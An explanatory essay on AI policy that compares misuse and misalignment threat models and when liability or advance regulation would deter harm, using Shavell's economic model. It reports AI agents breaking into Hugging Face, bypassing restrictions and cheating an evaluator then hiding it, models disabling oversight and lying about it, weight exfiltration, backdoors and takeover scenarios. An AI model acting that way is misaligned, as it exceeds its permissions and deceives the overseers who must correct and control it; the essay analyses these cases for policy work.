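# Misuse or misalignment: how the main threat you assume changes which AI policies are worth considering

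## Threat models, misuse, misalignment and legal liability

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations and public decisions through which governments try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does without giving up its benefits. Its instruments include safety tests, licences, fines and lawsuits. People who propose such instruments usually have one main danger in mind. Some worry about criminals, terrorists or hostile states using AI to do harm, and others about AI systems that act against everyone's wishes and that nobody can stop. Proposals often do not state which danger they assume, although a measure that works well against human wrongdoers may do nothing about a system that has escaped control.

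### Threat models

A threat model is a stated account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, to whom and on what scale. "A small group with no scientific training uses a chatbot to make a pathogen and infects a city" is a rough threat model. So is "AI agents in training at a company break out onto the internet and copy themselves to machines that nobody can trace". (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision.)

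The term "threat model" is common in computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a computer system or a piece of data. A threat does not need a human attacker. NIST counts any circumstance or event that could do damage, which would include a flood in the server room or a program that goes wrong.

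Two people can agree on the facts about a technology and still want opposite policies. Suppose two officials accept that a company's new model can break into almost any computer network. One fears that criminals will use the model, so she wants the company to keep it to itself. Her colleague fears that the model will break into networks without anyone telling it to. He thinks secrecy would make this danger worse, because the model would still be running inside the company with no outsider watching, so he wants the company to give independent testers access.

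His worry has a precedent. Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. OpenAI attributed the break-ins mainly to a research model it used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

Experts then disagreed over what the incident meant. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treated it as a warning about capable agents whose goals conflict with human intentions. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, made no recommendations, but it reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that legislators might adapt. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, saw the same events as a company's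 familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They argued that liability for corporate misconduct already gives enough ground for action, without a contested theory of catastrophe. Both readings can be true, since a company can be careless with a misaligned system, but they lead legislators to different areas of law.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped produce, calls it malicious use. It documents cases including scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. It also reports that several developers (the companies that train AI models) added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological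 weapons.

In a case of misuse, the AI system may do exactly what its user asks, so its obedience does not protect against harm and may add to the danger.

The distinction between intended and unintended harm is fairly old for the field. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) noted that research on AI safety dealt with harm that designers and users did not intend. They studied the deliberate use of AI to harm others, which had received less attention.

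Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Developers may reward a system for something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

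Unlike an ordinary mistake, misalignment may grow worse as the system improves. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle lacks knowledge, and a better chatbot will probably get the date right. In a passage of the UN panel's brief that appears in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the experts point out that better planning and problem-solving can strengthen misaligned behaviour, because the system becomes more effective at reaching the wrong goal. Policymakers therefore can't assume that the problem will fade as the technology matures.

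Tucker and colleagues object to words such as "goal" and "cheat" on the grounds that software has no intentions, and they warn against reading the text that agents produce while they work as a record of human motives. The definition of misalignment can still hold, because it concerns a pattern in what a system does, and a system that repeatedly gets around its restrictions is a problem for its owner whether or not it has anything like a mind.

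Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". They set aside the slower process in which people gradually lose control by depending too heavily on AI. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

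An AI system would undermine human control only if it had the ability to do so, a tendency to use that ability, and surroundings that gave it the opportunity. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged, in a report he chaired, that existing systems were not capable enough. By September, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, had said that all three conditions were present in a real system that summer.

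The UN panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control more loosely. It counts control as lost once people can no longer depend on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. This definition sets no condition on how hard recovery must be, so it could cover an episode that engineers end within days. The stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report* is more useful for judging policies, because some remedies are possible only when society can recover from the harm.

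Misalignment is a tendency and loss of control is an outcome, and either can occur without the other. An early version of one leading chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and told one that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody had intended such messages, so the chatbot was misaligned, but it could not carry out the threats and nobody lost control of anything. The agents at OpenAI went much further. They bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and although no human directed the individual steps, people still stopped them.

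Loss of control without misalignment is less familiar. It might happen if somebody built or instructed an AI system to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues mention three possible motives: malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, and an emotional attachment that makes a person want to free a system from its restrictions. Such a system would be doing what its user wanted. If the user meant harm, the loss of control would result from misuse, and a policy aimed only at misaligned systems would not address it.

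### Three ways law changes a company's behaviour

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the legal means of making AI developers more careful by whether they act before anything has gone wrong, when a company breaks a rule, or after somebody has suffered harm.

The law can address leaks from a fuel depot in three ways. Under an advance rule, a regulator refuses to let the depot open until its tanks have a second wall. Under a penalty for breaking the rule, an inspector who later finds a single-walled tank fines the owner, even if no fuel has leaked. Liability applies only after harm has occurred. If fuel leaks into a neighbour's well, the neighbour sues and a court orders the owner to pay.

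An advance rule for AI might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to get a licence before training certain models. Penalties for breaking such a rule range from fines to criminal punishment in the worst cases. Liability instead lets the company choose its own precautions and relies on the risk of a lawsuit to make it choose well.

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, the economist and legal scholar Shavell (1993) classified legal methods by when they act, what kind of sanction they use and who starts them, and argued that different harms call for different methods. Regulators can act before anyone is harmed, but a liability claim normally has to be started by a victim, who cannot sue until harm has occurred.

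A regulator who writes rules in advance must know which precautions matter, but usually knows less about AI than the companies do. A court considers one case after the harm has occurred, so it can adapt its decision to the facts. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this adaptability as an advantage of liability, and add that an industry finds it harder to win over many courts than a single agency. They would still choose regulation if they could have only one.

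In practice the methods support each other. Courts often treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence that a company was careless, although complying with the law does not usually clear the company. Legislators also combine the methods. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would expose companies that build or run AI agents to both civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright.

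### Forms of liability and damages

Liability here means a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which a court enforces after the harm occurs. Lawyers in the United States and Britain call this area tort law. The details differ between countries and US states, and courts have decided few cases about the developers of general-purpose AI. The outlines below follow American law.

**Negligence** is liability that arises only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, the victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that the victim suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the failure caused the injury. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a company's researchers test a new model by having it write a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine.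 The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of computers. The company may have to pay if a careful developer would have closed the hole, but the victims bear the loss if the company took every reasonable precaution.

**Strict liability** removes that defence, so the defendant pays however careful it was. American courts apply the rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and to people who keep wild animals. If a tiger escapes from a well-built cage and mauls a passer-by, its keeper still pays. A court could conceivably add the development of the most capable AI models to the list, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large, but Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts would hesitate.

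**Product liability** makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product legally responsible for the injuries it causes. If a car leaves the factory with a badly fitted brake line and crashes, the injured driver can sue the carmaker without proving that anyone was careless. Liability that doesn't require proof of carelessness is called strict, but product liability is only partly strict. When a complaint concerns the design of every car in the range, American courts have tended since 1998 to weigh the risks of the design against its usefulness, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, and that test is closer to negligence.

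It is also uncertain whether an AI model is a "product". Most courts that have considered the question for software have decided that it is not, unless it was part of a physical object. Software companies have also protected themselves with user contracts that disclaim responsibility for almost everything.

These rules decide whether a defendant pays, and the amount depends on the kind of damages. **Compensatory damages** aim to put the victim in the position they would have been in without the harm. If the escaped worm wipes a clinic's records and the clinic spends $200,000 on restoring them, the court awards $200,000. **Punitive damages** are added to compensation to punish the defendant or to deter it and others. If the company's engineers had warned in writing of the hole and its managers had ignored them to save a week, the court might add, say, $600,000, even though the clinic's loss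 was the same.

Existing law can in principle cover both misuse and misalignment. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells an AI model to make money. The model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. They also imagine a criminal who builds a destructive worm with a model that its developer released without reasonable safeguards. They find it plausible that the developer would be liable for its own carelessness in both cases. But in both cases there is a victim who can sue, the courts still function and the defendant has money to pay.

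Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how three Harvard researchers draw on medieval English law for a theory of responsibility for AI. The law controlled dangerous dogs through their owners, while people hunted down wolves, which nobody could control. A chatbot that helps a swindler is like the dog, because it has a company behind it. An AI system that nobody can recall or switch off may be closer to the wolf, and it may do its damage before any court can act. Anyone judging an AI policy therefore has to ask which of these tools would still work against a given threat.

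## How to describe a threat so that it can guide policy

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. To prevent a repeat, a legislator needs to know where the agent was running as well as whether the cause was misuse or misalignment. If an extortionist rented the agent from its developer, the developer could have closed his account, but if he downloaded the model and ran it on his own computer, nobody could have cut him off. Both cases are misuse, but a rule requiring developers to monitor their customers would help only in the first.

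### Five facts to record

A description of a threat is detailed enough to guide policy if it answers these questions:

1. Who intends the harm, if anyone?
2. Who controls the model at the time: its developer, a customer, a thief, a government, or somebody who downloaded it?
3. Could the developer have prevented the harm?
4. How large is the harm?
5. Do courts and government still function afterwards?

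Intent determines whose behaviour a policy has to change. If an extortionist attacked the hospital, punishing him may deter others. If nobody wanted the attack, there is no criminal to deter, and the developer has to change how it trains and supervises the agent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse from misalignment for this reason. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.) The paper proposes countering misuse by giving only vetted users access to dangerous abilities and by protecting the model from theft. Against misalignment, it proposes improving the model's training and, in case that fails, treating the model like an untrustworthy employee by limiting its access and checking its work.

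Sometimes neither a person nor an AI system is to blame. In the 2010 "flash crash", share-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses the crash to illustrate harm for which no single group is accountable. Suing one trading firm would probably not prevent another crash, so the remedy has to be a market-wide rule.

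The cause of a threat may also be mixed or unclear. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a database that by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They could not name either a human or an AI system as the cause of 21% of the risks they classified, because the description was ambiguous or the harm came from humans and AI interacting. A policy designer should be free to list the cause as "both" or "unclear".

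Who controls a model determines whom a rule can reach in time. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so any limit has to apply before release. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) proposes limits on the open release of the most powerful models, to stop malicious people from removing their safeguards.

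The right form of liability also depends on who controls the model. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that product liability misses many cases in which a model causes harm without a commercial sale, such as when the developer uses it only internally or when someone steals it. Negligence can cover both situations.

A threat description is more useful if it also states what the model could reach. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's access, such as an internet connection, from its permissions, such as authority to make payments. An agent with no route into the hospital's network could not have attacked it, whoever was in control and whatever they wanted.

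Pressure on the developer can do good only if the developer could have prevented the harm. If the extortionist openly asked for help with extortion and the agent complied, better safeguards might have stopped him. But if he used a chatbot only to translate a polite email that tricked a nurse into revealing her password, no developer could reliably have told that email from an honest one. In that case, making the developer pay would mostly raise its costs, and training the hospital's staff would probably do more to prevent such attacks.

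The size of the harm determines whether compensation is a sensible remedy. A court can estimate what a week without computers costs a hospital. A pandemic that kills millions would cost more than any company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters companies much less. Lawsuits also work poorly when each victim loses very little. If an AI system overcharges a million people by $3 each, hardly anyone will sue, and a regulator's fine would work better.

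The size of a harm doesn't determine whether courts survive it. *AI-enabled coups* considers a small group that uses AI to seize power. Such a coup might kill few people but leave its victims with no independent judge to hear them. Harm is *compensable* if a court can still award damages afterwards and the defendant can pay them. When harm is not compensable, a policy has to work before the harm happens, for example through a rule set in advance.

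### Ngo's case for dropping the split

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed, partly as a provocation, to stop dividing threats into misuse and misalignment. He would usually describe a threat without saying whether a human or an AI is behind the harm.

Ngo's argument starts from the change in AI from tools to agents. A person who misuses a tool guides it throughout, but a person who misuses an agent gives it an order and leaves it to work alone. After that, the agent may behave just like one that started without any order. The two cases then differ only in how they began, and Ngo doubts that this is the best way to divide threats.

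He finds that the technical work overlaps as well:

- Developers need to monitor what AI systems do and what users ask of them, and much of the same equipment serves both purposes.
- A misaligned model might behave well until some situation makes it change course. A saboteur might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In both cases researchers have to find the inputs that cause the switch.
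- One AI might send another a hidden message that leads it to do something bad. This resembles a *jailbreak*, in which a person words a request so that it gets around a model's safeguards.

Ngo thinks the actor involved matters more for policy, and he uses biological weapons as his example. People usually imagine terrorists who download an open model and use it to build a weapon, which is a reason to restrict open models. But states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state that wants such a weapon will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, while open models could help everyone else prepare defences. A policy designer who fears states might therefore want more open models, even though both threats are misuse of AI to build the same kind of weapon.

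Misalignment varies in the same way. Ngo contrasts a misaligned model on a lone server in the Bahamas with one that a company has deployed to a million people and one used throughout a major military.

Ngo would replace the categories of misuse and misalignment with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. These could include a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He says that most of the time nobody needs to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. The coalition's size matters more, because fear of small groups is a reason to keep AI in few hands, while fear of large ones is a reason to spread it. Ngo suspected that US Democrats worried more about small groups and Republicans about large ones, and he wanted a description of the threat that would keep AI safety from splitting along party lines.

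The biological weapons example is convincing, and it is why the list above includes the question of who controls the model. But it doesn't show that intent is irrelevant, and the technical overlap is only partial. Vetting customers, for example, doesn't stop a model from misbehaving for honest customers. Some precautions may even work against each other, which a designer who ignores the source of the danger could easily miss. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a malicious person can do more with a system that reliably follows orders.

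Ngo's definition of a coalition is also narrow. It covers only attempts to grab power, so it leaves out an ordinary swindler and an agent that wrecks a hospital's network while pursuing a harmless goal.

### Why courts need to know who intended what

The best reply to Ngo is that criminal liability often depends on the defendant's state of mind. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States require proof that the defendant acted knowingly. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. An extortionist who orders an agent into the hospital's network clearly has that intent.

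If an AI agent breaks in without being told to, criminal liability is much less clear. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, according to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). They think a prosecutor could still accuse a company of recklessness if it deliberately switched off safeguards and left a capable model some route to the internet. British law may have a similar gap. Its hacking statute dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether carelessly releasing a system that can do such damage should be a crime.

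In August 2026, an American appeals court considered who had acted when an AI agent visited a website. Perplexity, an AI company, offered an assistant that shopped on Amazon through its users' accounts, and Amazon sued under the federal hacking law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the users who gave the orders, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The ruling depended partly on the fact that the assistant worked through each user's own machine, and the judges left room for a different result with more autonomous agents. Still, a person giving the order was central to the case, though Ngo thinks that step matters least.

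Ramakrishnan shows that a lack of intent can still hinder a lawsuit for damages, even though negligence does not require intent. For example, a developer's carelessness might lead its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. A human salesman who did this could be liable for fraud, but in the AI's case no person meant to deceive anyone, so the customer has to rely on negligence. Existing negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances, and this customer would get nothing.

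Ngo's proposal therefore suits an engineer who is building a monitoring system better than a legislator who is drafting a statute. The legislator has to record both the actor and the intent. One workable way to ask about intent comes from a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, where Rob Bensinger suggested asking whether the people who turned the AI on wanted the outcome. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as a danger to humanity's survival.)

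### Sorting hard cases

The questions bring out the differences between three examples from van der Merwe and colleagues.

The worm that escapes from a company's own test is a case of careless development. Nobody intended the damage, the developer was in control, and better containment would have prevented it. It is neither misuse nor clearly misalignment, since the model wrote what the researchers asked for, so a policy designer who had only those two labels could not classify it.

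When a model run by a customer hacks into bank accounts to make money, and nobody intended the harm, the threat is autonomous misbehaviour. The developer could have prevented the theft only if testing would have revealed the model's tendency to do this, so a policy might require such tests. When a criminal builds a worm with a poorly safeguarded model, the misuse is intentional. The criminal is the obvious person to punish, but he may have no money or be impossible to find, and the developer could have made his work much harder.

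Harm is harder to classify as misuse or misalignment when a user has ordered an AI to act without limits. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted. Suppose a customer gives an agent such an order and the agent disables a hospital's network while carrying it out. The customer did not want that, but he accepted whatever might happen. Critch and Russell use the term "wilful indifference" for AI creators who foresee harm as a side effect and go ahead anyway, and it fits a reckless user equally well. The description should say that nobody intended the harm and that the user ignored an obvious risk. Liability for the user then becomes worth considering, as does a duty on the developer to build agents that keep to certain limits whatever their orders.

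A company's own leadership might also misuse its model. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, which covers a hacker with an account but not a chief executive who tells his staff to use the model against the company's critics. He intends the harm, so it is misuse in the ordinary sense. The usual safeguards against misuse fail because he is in charge of them. He can order an exception to the monitoring, and security against thieves does not stop someone with authorized access. Scrutiny has to come from people he does not command. *AI-enabled coups* mentions audits to check that nobody has made a model secretly loyal to them, and openness about what a company's AI can do. His victims can probably sue if he wants money, but they may have no court to go to if he wants control of the state.

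Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gains control of the model and can run it without the developer's safeguards. The thief intends the harm but may work for a foreign intelligence service beyond the reach of any court. The developer can prevent the harm only before the theft, so the policy has to concern security. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider it plausible that developers should have a legal duty to secure the weights of sufficiently dangerous models. Shah and colleagues describe a case in which a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, and they would apply the precautions against both misuse and misalignment.

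A slow disaster with many contributors is the hardest to classify. AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* describes Bob, who is deciding whether to let an AI system plan his business strategy. He suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but his business would struggle without one. Eventually the systems devote all the resources in the universe to thriving businesses, and the future is worthless. The essay's question is whether this was misuse, misalignment or an accident, but the label hardly matters for policy. Bob's contribution is tiny, nobody could sue him for a disaster centuries away, and his business would suffer if he alone abstained, so only a rule that also binds his competitors would change his choice.

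### Misuse can be total and misalignment can be small

People often make the mistake of treating misuse as the manageable danger and misalignment as the one that could end humanity. *Alignment is not all you need* sets out a version of this view, in which society can handle most misuse with existing methods, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, but nobody is sure how to solve misalignment. The typical examples encourage this mistake, because people tend to picture a scam when they think of misuse and human extinction when they think of misalignment.

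Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misuse could be just as catastrophic as misalignment. If an AI system could dominate humanity and reliably did what its owners wanted, its owners could dominate humanity. They might take power covertly, or manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. Successful alignment would make this easier, because such a plan requires a system that follows orders. The argument concerns hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but creating a pathogen that spreads around the world would not require AI that advanced.

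The damage from misalignment can be modest. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, but both companies are still in business and the courts still function. Experts quoted in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) expected the victims of such a breach to sue the agent's creator first. They thought victims might also be able to sue the company that deployed the agent, or even the company it broke into.

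The mistake leads to bad policy in both directions. A designer who thinks of misuse as small may rely on lawsuits to prevent an engineered pandemic. One who thinks of misalignment as total may dismiss liability altogether, although it could make companies more careful with the agents they run today. It is safer to record the cause and the compensability of the harm separately:

| | Compensable harm | Harm that is not compensable |
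|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A swindler uses an AI-generated voice to trick a family out of $20,000. | A small group uses AI to make a pathogen that kills millions of people. |
| **Misalignment** | AI agents in a test break into another company's computers. | AI systems escape human control, and nobody can stop them or enforce a judgment. |

Liability after the event can work only for compensable harm, in the left-hand column. There, the row helps to decide whom to sue and which precautions to demand. Accidents such as the escaped worm fit neither row, but the harm they cause can also be divided into compensable and non-compensable.

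Which column a case belongs in depends on the defendant as well as the harm. If an AI agent causes $5 billion of damage, a company worth $500 billion can pay for it. A start-up with $50 million in the bank can pay only one per cent, and the victims bear the rest even though the courts are still working.

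## How to test whether liability would deter the harm

Even where the courts work and the defendant has money, liability may do little to prevent a harm. It motivates a company to take precautions only to the extent that the company expects to pay damages, and the company may expect to pay much less than its victims would lose. In several papers from the 1980s, Steven Shavell worked out what causes this gap and when it is so wide that society needs rules set in advance.

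### Shavell's conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points. Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does, but badly when they couldn't pay for all the harm or are unlikely to be sued. It is also often cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check even companies that never harm anyone.

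*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives two examples. In the first, a man cuts down a tree in his garden and it hits his neighbour's garage. Liability suits this case because no regulator knows about the tree, the neighbour can see who felled it, and the man can probably pay for a garage. Liability suits the second example, asbestos, much less. A worker may develop lung cancer long after he breathed in the dust, he can't easily prove that his job caused it, and the claims of all the workers together may exceed what the company owns.

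Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied *judgment-proof* defendants, who cannot pay everything they owe. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The company may build the plant when a coal-fired one would be better for society, and may then spend too little on safety.

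Negligence loses less of its deterrent effect than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a start-up has $20 million and its product has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A safety system costing $1.8 million would cut the chance to 2%, preventing $8 million of harm on average. Under strict liability, the system would save the start-up only 8% of $20 million, or $1.6 million, so the start-up would not buy it. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages. If a court would count the system as reasonable care, buying it would remove the whole 10% chance of losing $20 million. That is worth $2 million, so the start-up would buy the system. With only $15 million, however, it would not buy the system under either rule.

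Negligence is also the more likely rule for AI companies, at least if American courts see AI as socially useful, according to law professor Ryan Calo, who spoke to Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

### Six questions about a threat

Applied to AI, Shavell's conditions turn into these questions:

1. Will anyone notice the harm and trace it to the AI system?
2. Can somebody sue?
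3. Will a court still function?
4. Can the defendant pay?
5. Will judgment come soon enough to affect the decision?
6. Does the defendant believe that the risk is real?

If a criminal uses an AI system to steal somebody's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, let alone which model it was. A court may not need to understand how an AI system works to find fault. Anat Lior, another law professor whom Axios quotes, says that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone, without studying the car's data. Somebody still has to know whose car it was before the court can hold anyone liable.

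Some harms give nobody a legal claim even when they are easy to trace. If AI-written propaganda swings an election, every voter has lost something, but none of them has an injury or damaged property as a result. The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over this. Public officials can sometimes act where victims can't or don't. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, which Axios took as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. The defendant's identity also matters, because the law generally shields governments from liability.

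A functioning court must be able to hear the case independently and enforce its decision, and it must be willing to award the full loss. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

AI developers vary greatly in their ability to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to judge, because they would have to persuade investors to put in more money just after a disaster. Trout's figures date from mid-2025, so applying the test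 now requires newer ones.

A lawsuit often takes years to reach a final judgment and can take decades. A company that must decide this month whether to release a model before its rival may care little about damages it might owe in ten years. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, $100 million in ten years is worth about $39 million today. Lawsuits can still affect a company before they end because they are expensive and unpleasant to fight. In August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits, which alleged among other things that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful deaths.

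The last question is whether the company believes its model is dangerous. A company that considers its model harmless won't pay to make it safer, however large the penalty. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize's value tends to win the auction. Similarly, the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Negligence law can add to the problem, because a company may avoid studying its model's risks for fear that the results would help somebody sue it.

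### The formula

In Shavell's model, a company spends an amount x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the harm. The company instead chooses the x that minimises x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}, where q is the chance of a suit and y is the company's assets. The formula uses min{h, y}, the smaller of the harm and the assets, because the company can't pay more than it has.

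For AI it is useful to separate the harm from the damages, because a court may award less than the victims lost. The payment that a company expects is then

**p × s × min(D, A)**

and the harm that society expects is

**p × H**

where

- p is the chance that the harm occurs,
- s is the chance that a suit succeeds and the victims collect the money,
- D is the damages that the court awards,
- A is the company's assets plus its insurance,
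- H is the harm.

The share of the expected harm that the company bears is its expected payment divided by the expected harm, or s × min(D, A) ÷ H. If the share is 100%, the company has as much financial reason to prevent the harm as society has.

Several of the six questions affect s, which can be low even when each step towards a payment is fairly likely. If victims notice a fraud 90% of the time, trace 75% of the frauds they notice to the right model, and win and collect in 60% of those cases, s is only about 0.4.

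Economists have often treated a low s and a low A as the same problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose distinguishing defendants who escape suit from those who can't pay. The distinction is useful to policy designers because the remedies differ. For example, requiring AI companies to keep better records of what their agents do would raise s but not A.

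When people die, D usually falls short of H. In the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explained that American courts tend to value a death below the figure regulators use. This is largely because the award leaves out what the life was worth to the person who died.

The chance p cancels out of the share only if the company estimates p correctly. If the true chance is 2% and the company believes it is 0.1%, its share is in effect one-twentieth as large.

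### Four illustrative cases

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume a company with A = $20 billion and a court that awards damages for the full harm, so D equals H.

| Case | Harm | s | Average payment if the harm occurs | Share the developer feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users commit fraud with the model | $50 million | 0.4 | $20 million | 40% |
| A misaligned agent hacks another company | $50 million | 0.6 | $30 million | 60% |
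| Terrorists use the model to start a pandemic | $2 trillion | 0.5 | $10 billion | 0.5% |
| Misaligned AI systems take over | Beyond any court's reach | 0 | Nothing | 0% |

The hack gets a higher s than the fraud because no criminal stands between the developer and the harm, and because the victim is a company, which probably keeps records of its network and employs lawyers. The fraud may have thousands of victims who never find out what tool the swindler used.

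For the pandemic, an s of 0.5 is generous, considering how hard it would be to show which model the terrorists used. But raising s would have little effect. Even if the victims were certain to win, the developer would expect to pay only 1% of the harm, because its $20 billion in assets is 1% of $2 trillion. With s still at 0.5, a developer with $500 billion would expect to pay 12.5%. In the fraud case, the company can already pay the $50 million many times over, so more assets would change nothing, but better tracing would help. If victims could trace every fraud they noticed, rather than 75% of them, the share would rise from about 40% to 54%. A designer who wants to repair liability should therefore find out which term is keeping the share low.

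In a takeover, no court could enforce a judgment, so s is zero. The product would then be zero however large the damages or the company's assets were.

### What partial deterrence buys

Liability can motivate some precautions even when the developer expects to pay only 0.5% of the harm. Suppose that checking the identity of customers who ask about virology would cut the chance of the pandemic from 3% to 2%. The checks would then be worth up to $20 billion to society (1% of $2 trillion), but they would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $100 million (1% × 0.5 × $20 billion). If liability were its only motive, the developer would pay for checks that cost $80 million but not for checks that cost $1 billion, although society would get back twenty times that amount.

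A negligence rule might strengthen the incentive a little. If a court would accept the checks as reasonable care, the developer would also escape liability for the remaining 2% and save $300 million in all. That is still only 1.5% of the checks' value to society.

Liability gives the developer even less reason to make a pandemic smaller. A precaution such as an early warning to health authorities might leave the chance of a pandemic unchanged but halve the damage. If the pandemic came, the warning would prevent $1 trillion in damage, but the developer would still go bankrupt because it would owe far more than it had. Weil argues, using the example of an AI system that kills a million people, that additional harm no longer affects a company's finances once the damages exceed what it can pay.

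In the fraud case, liability leaves a smaller gap. Suppose users are sure to commit $50 million of fraud a year and a filter would stop half of it. The filter is worth $25 million a year to society and $10 million to the developer, so the developer would build it if it cost $8 million but not if it cost $15 million.

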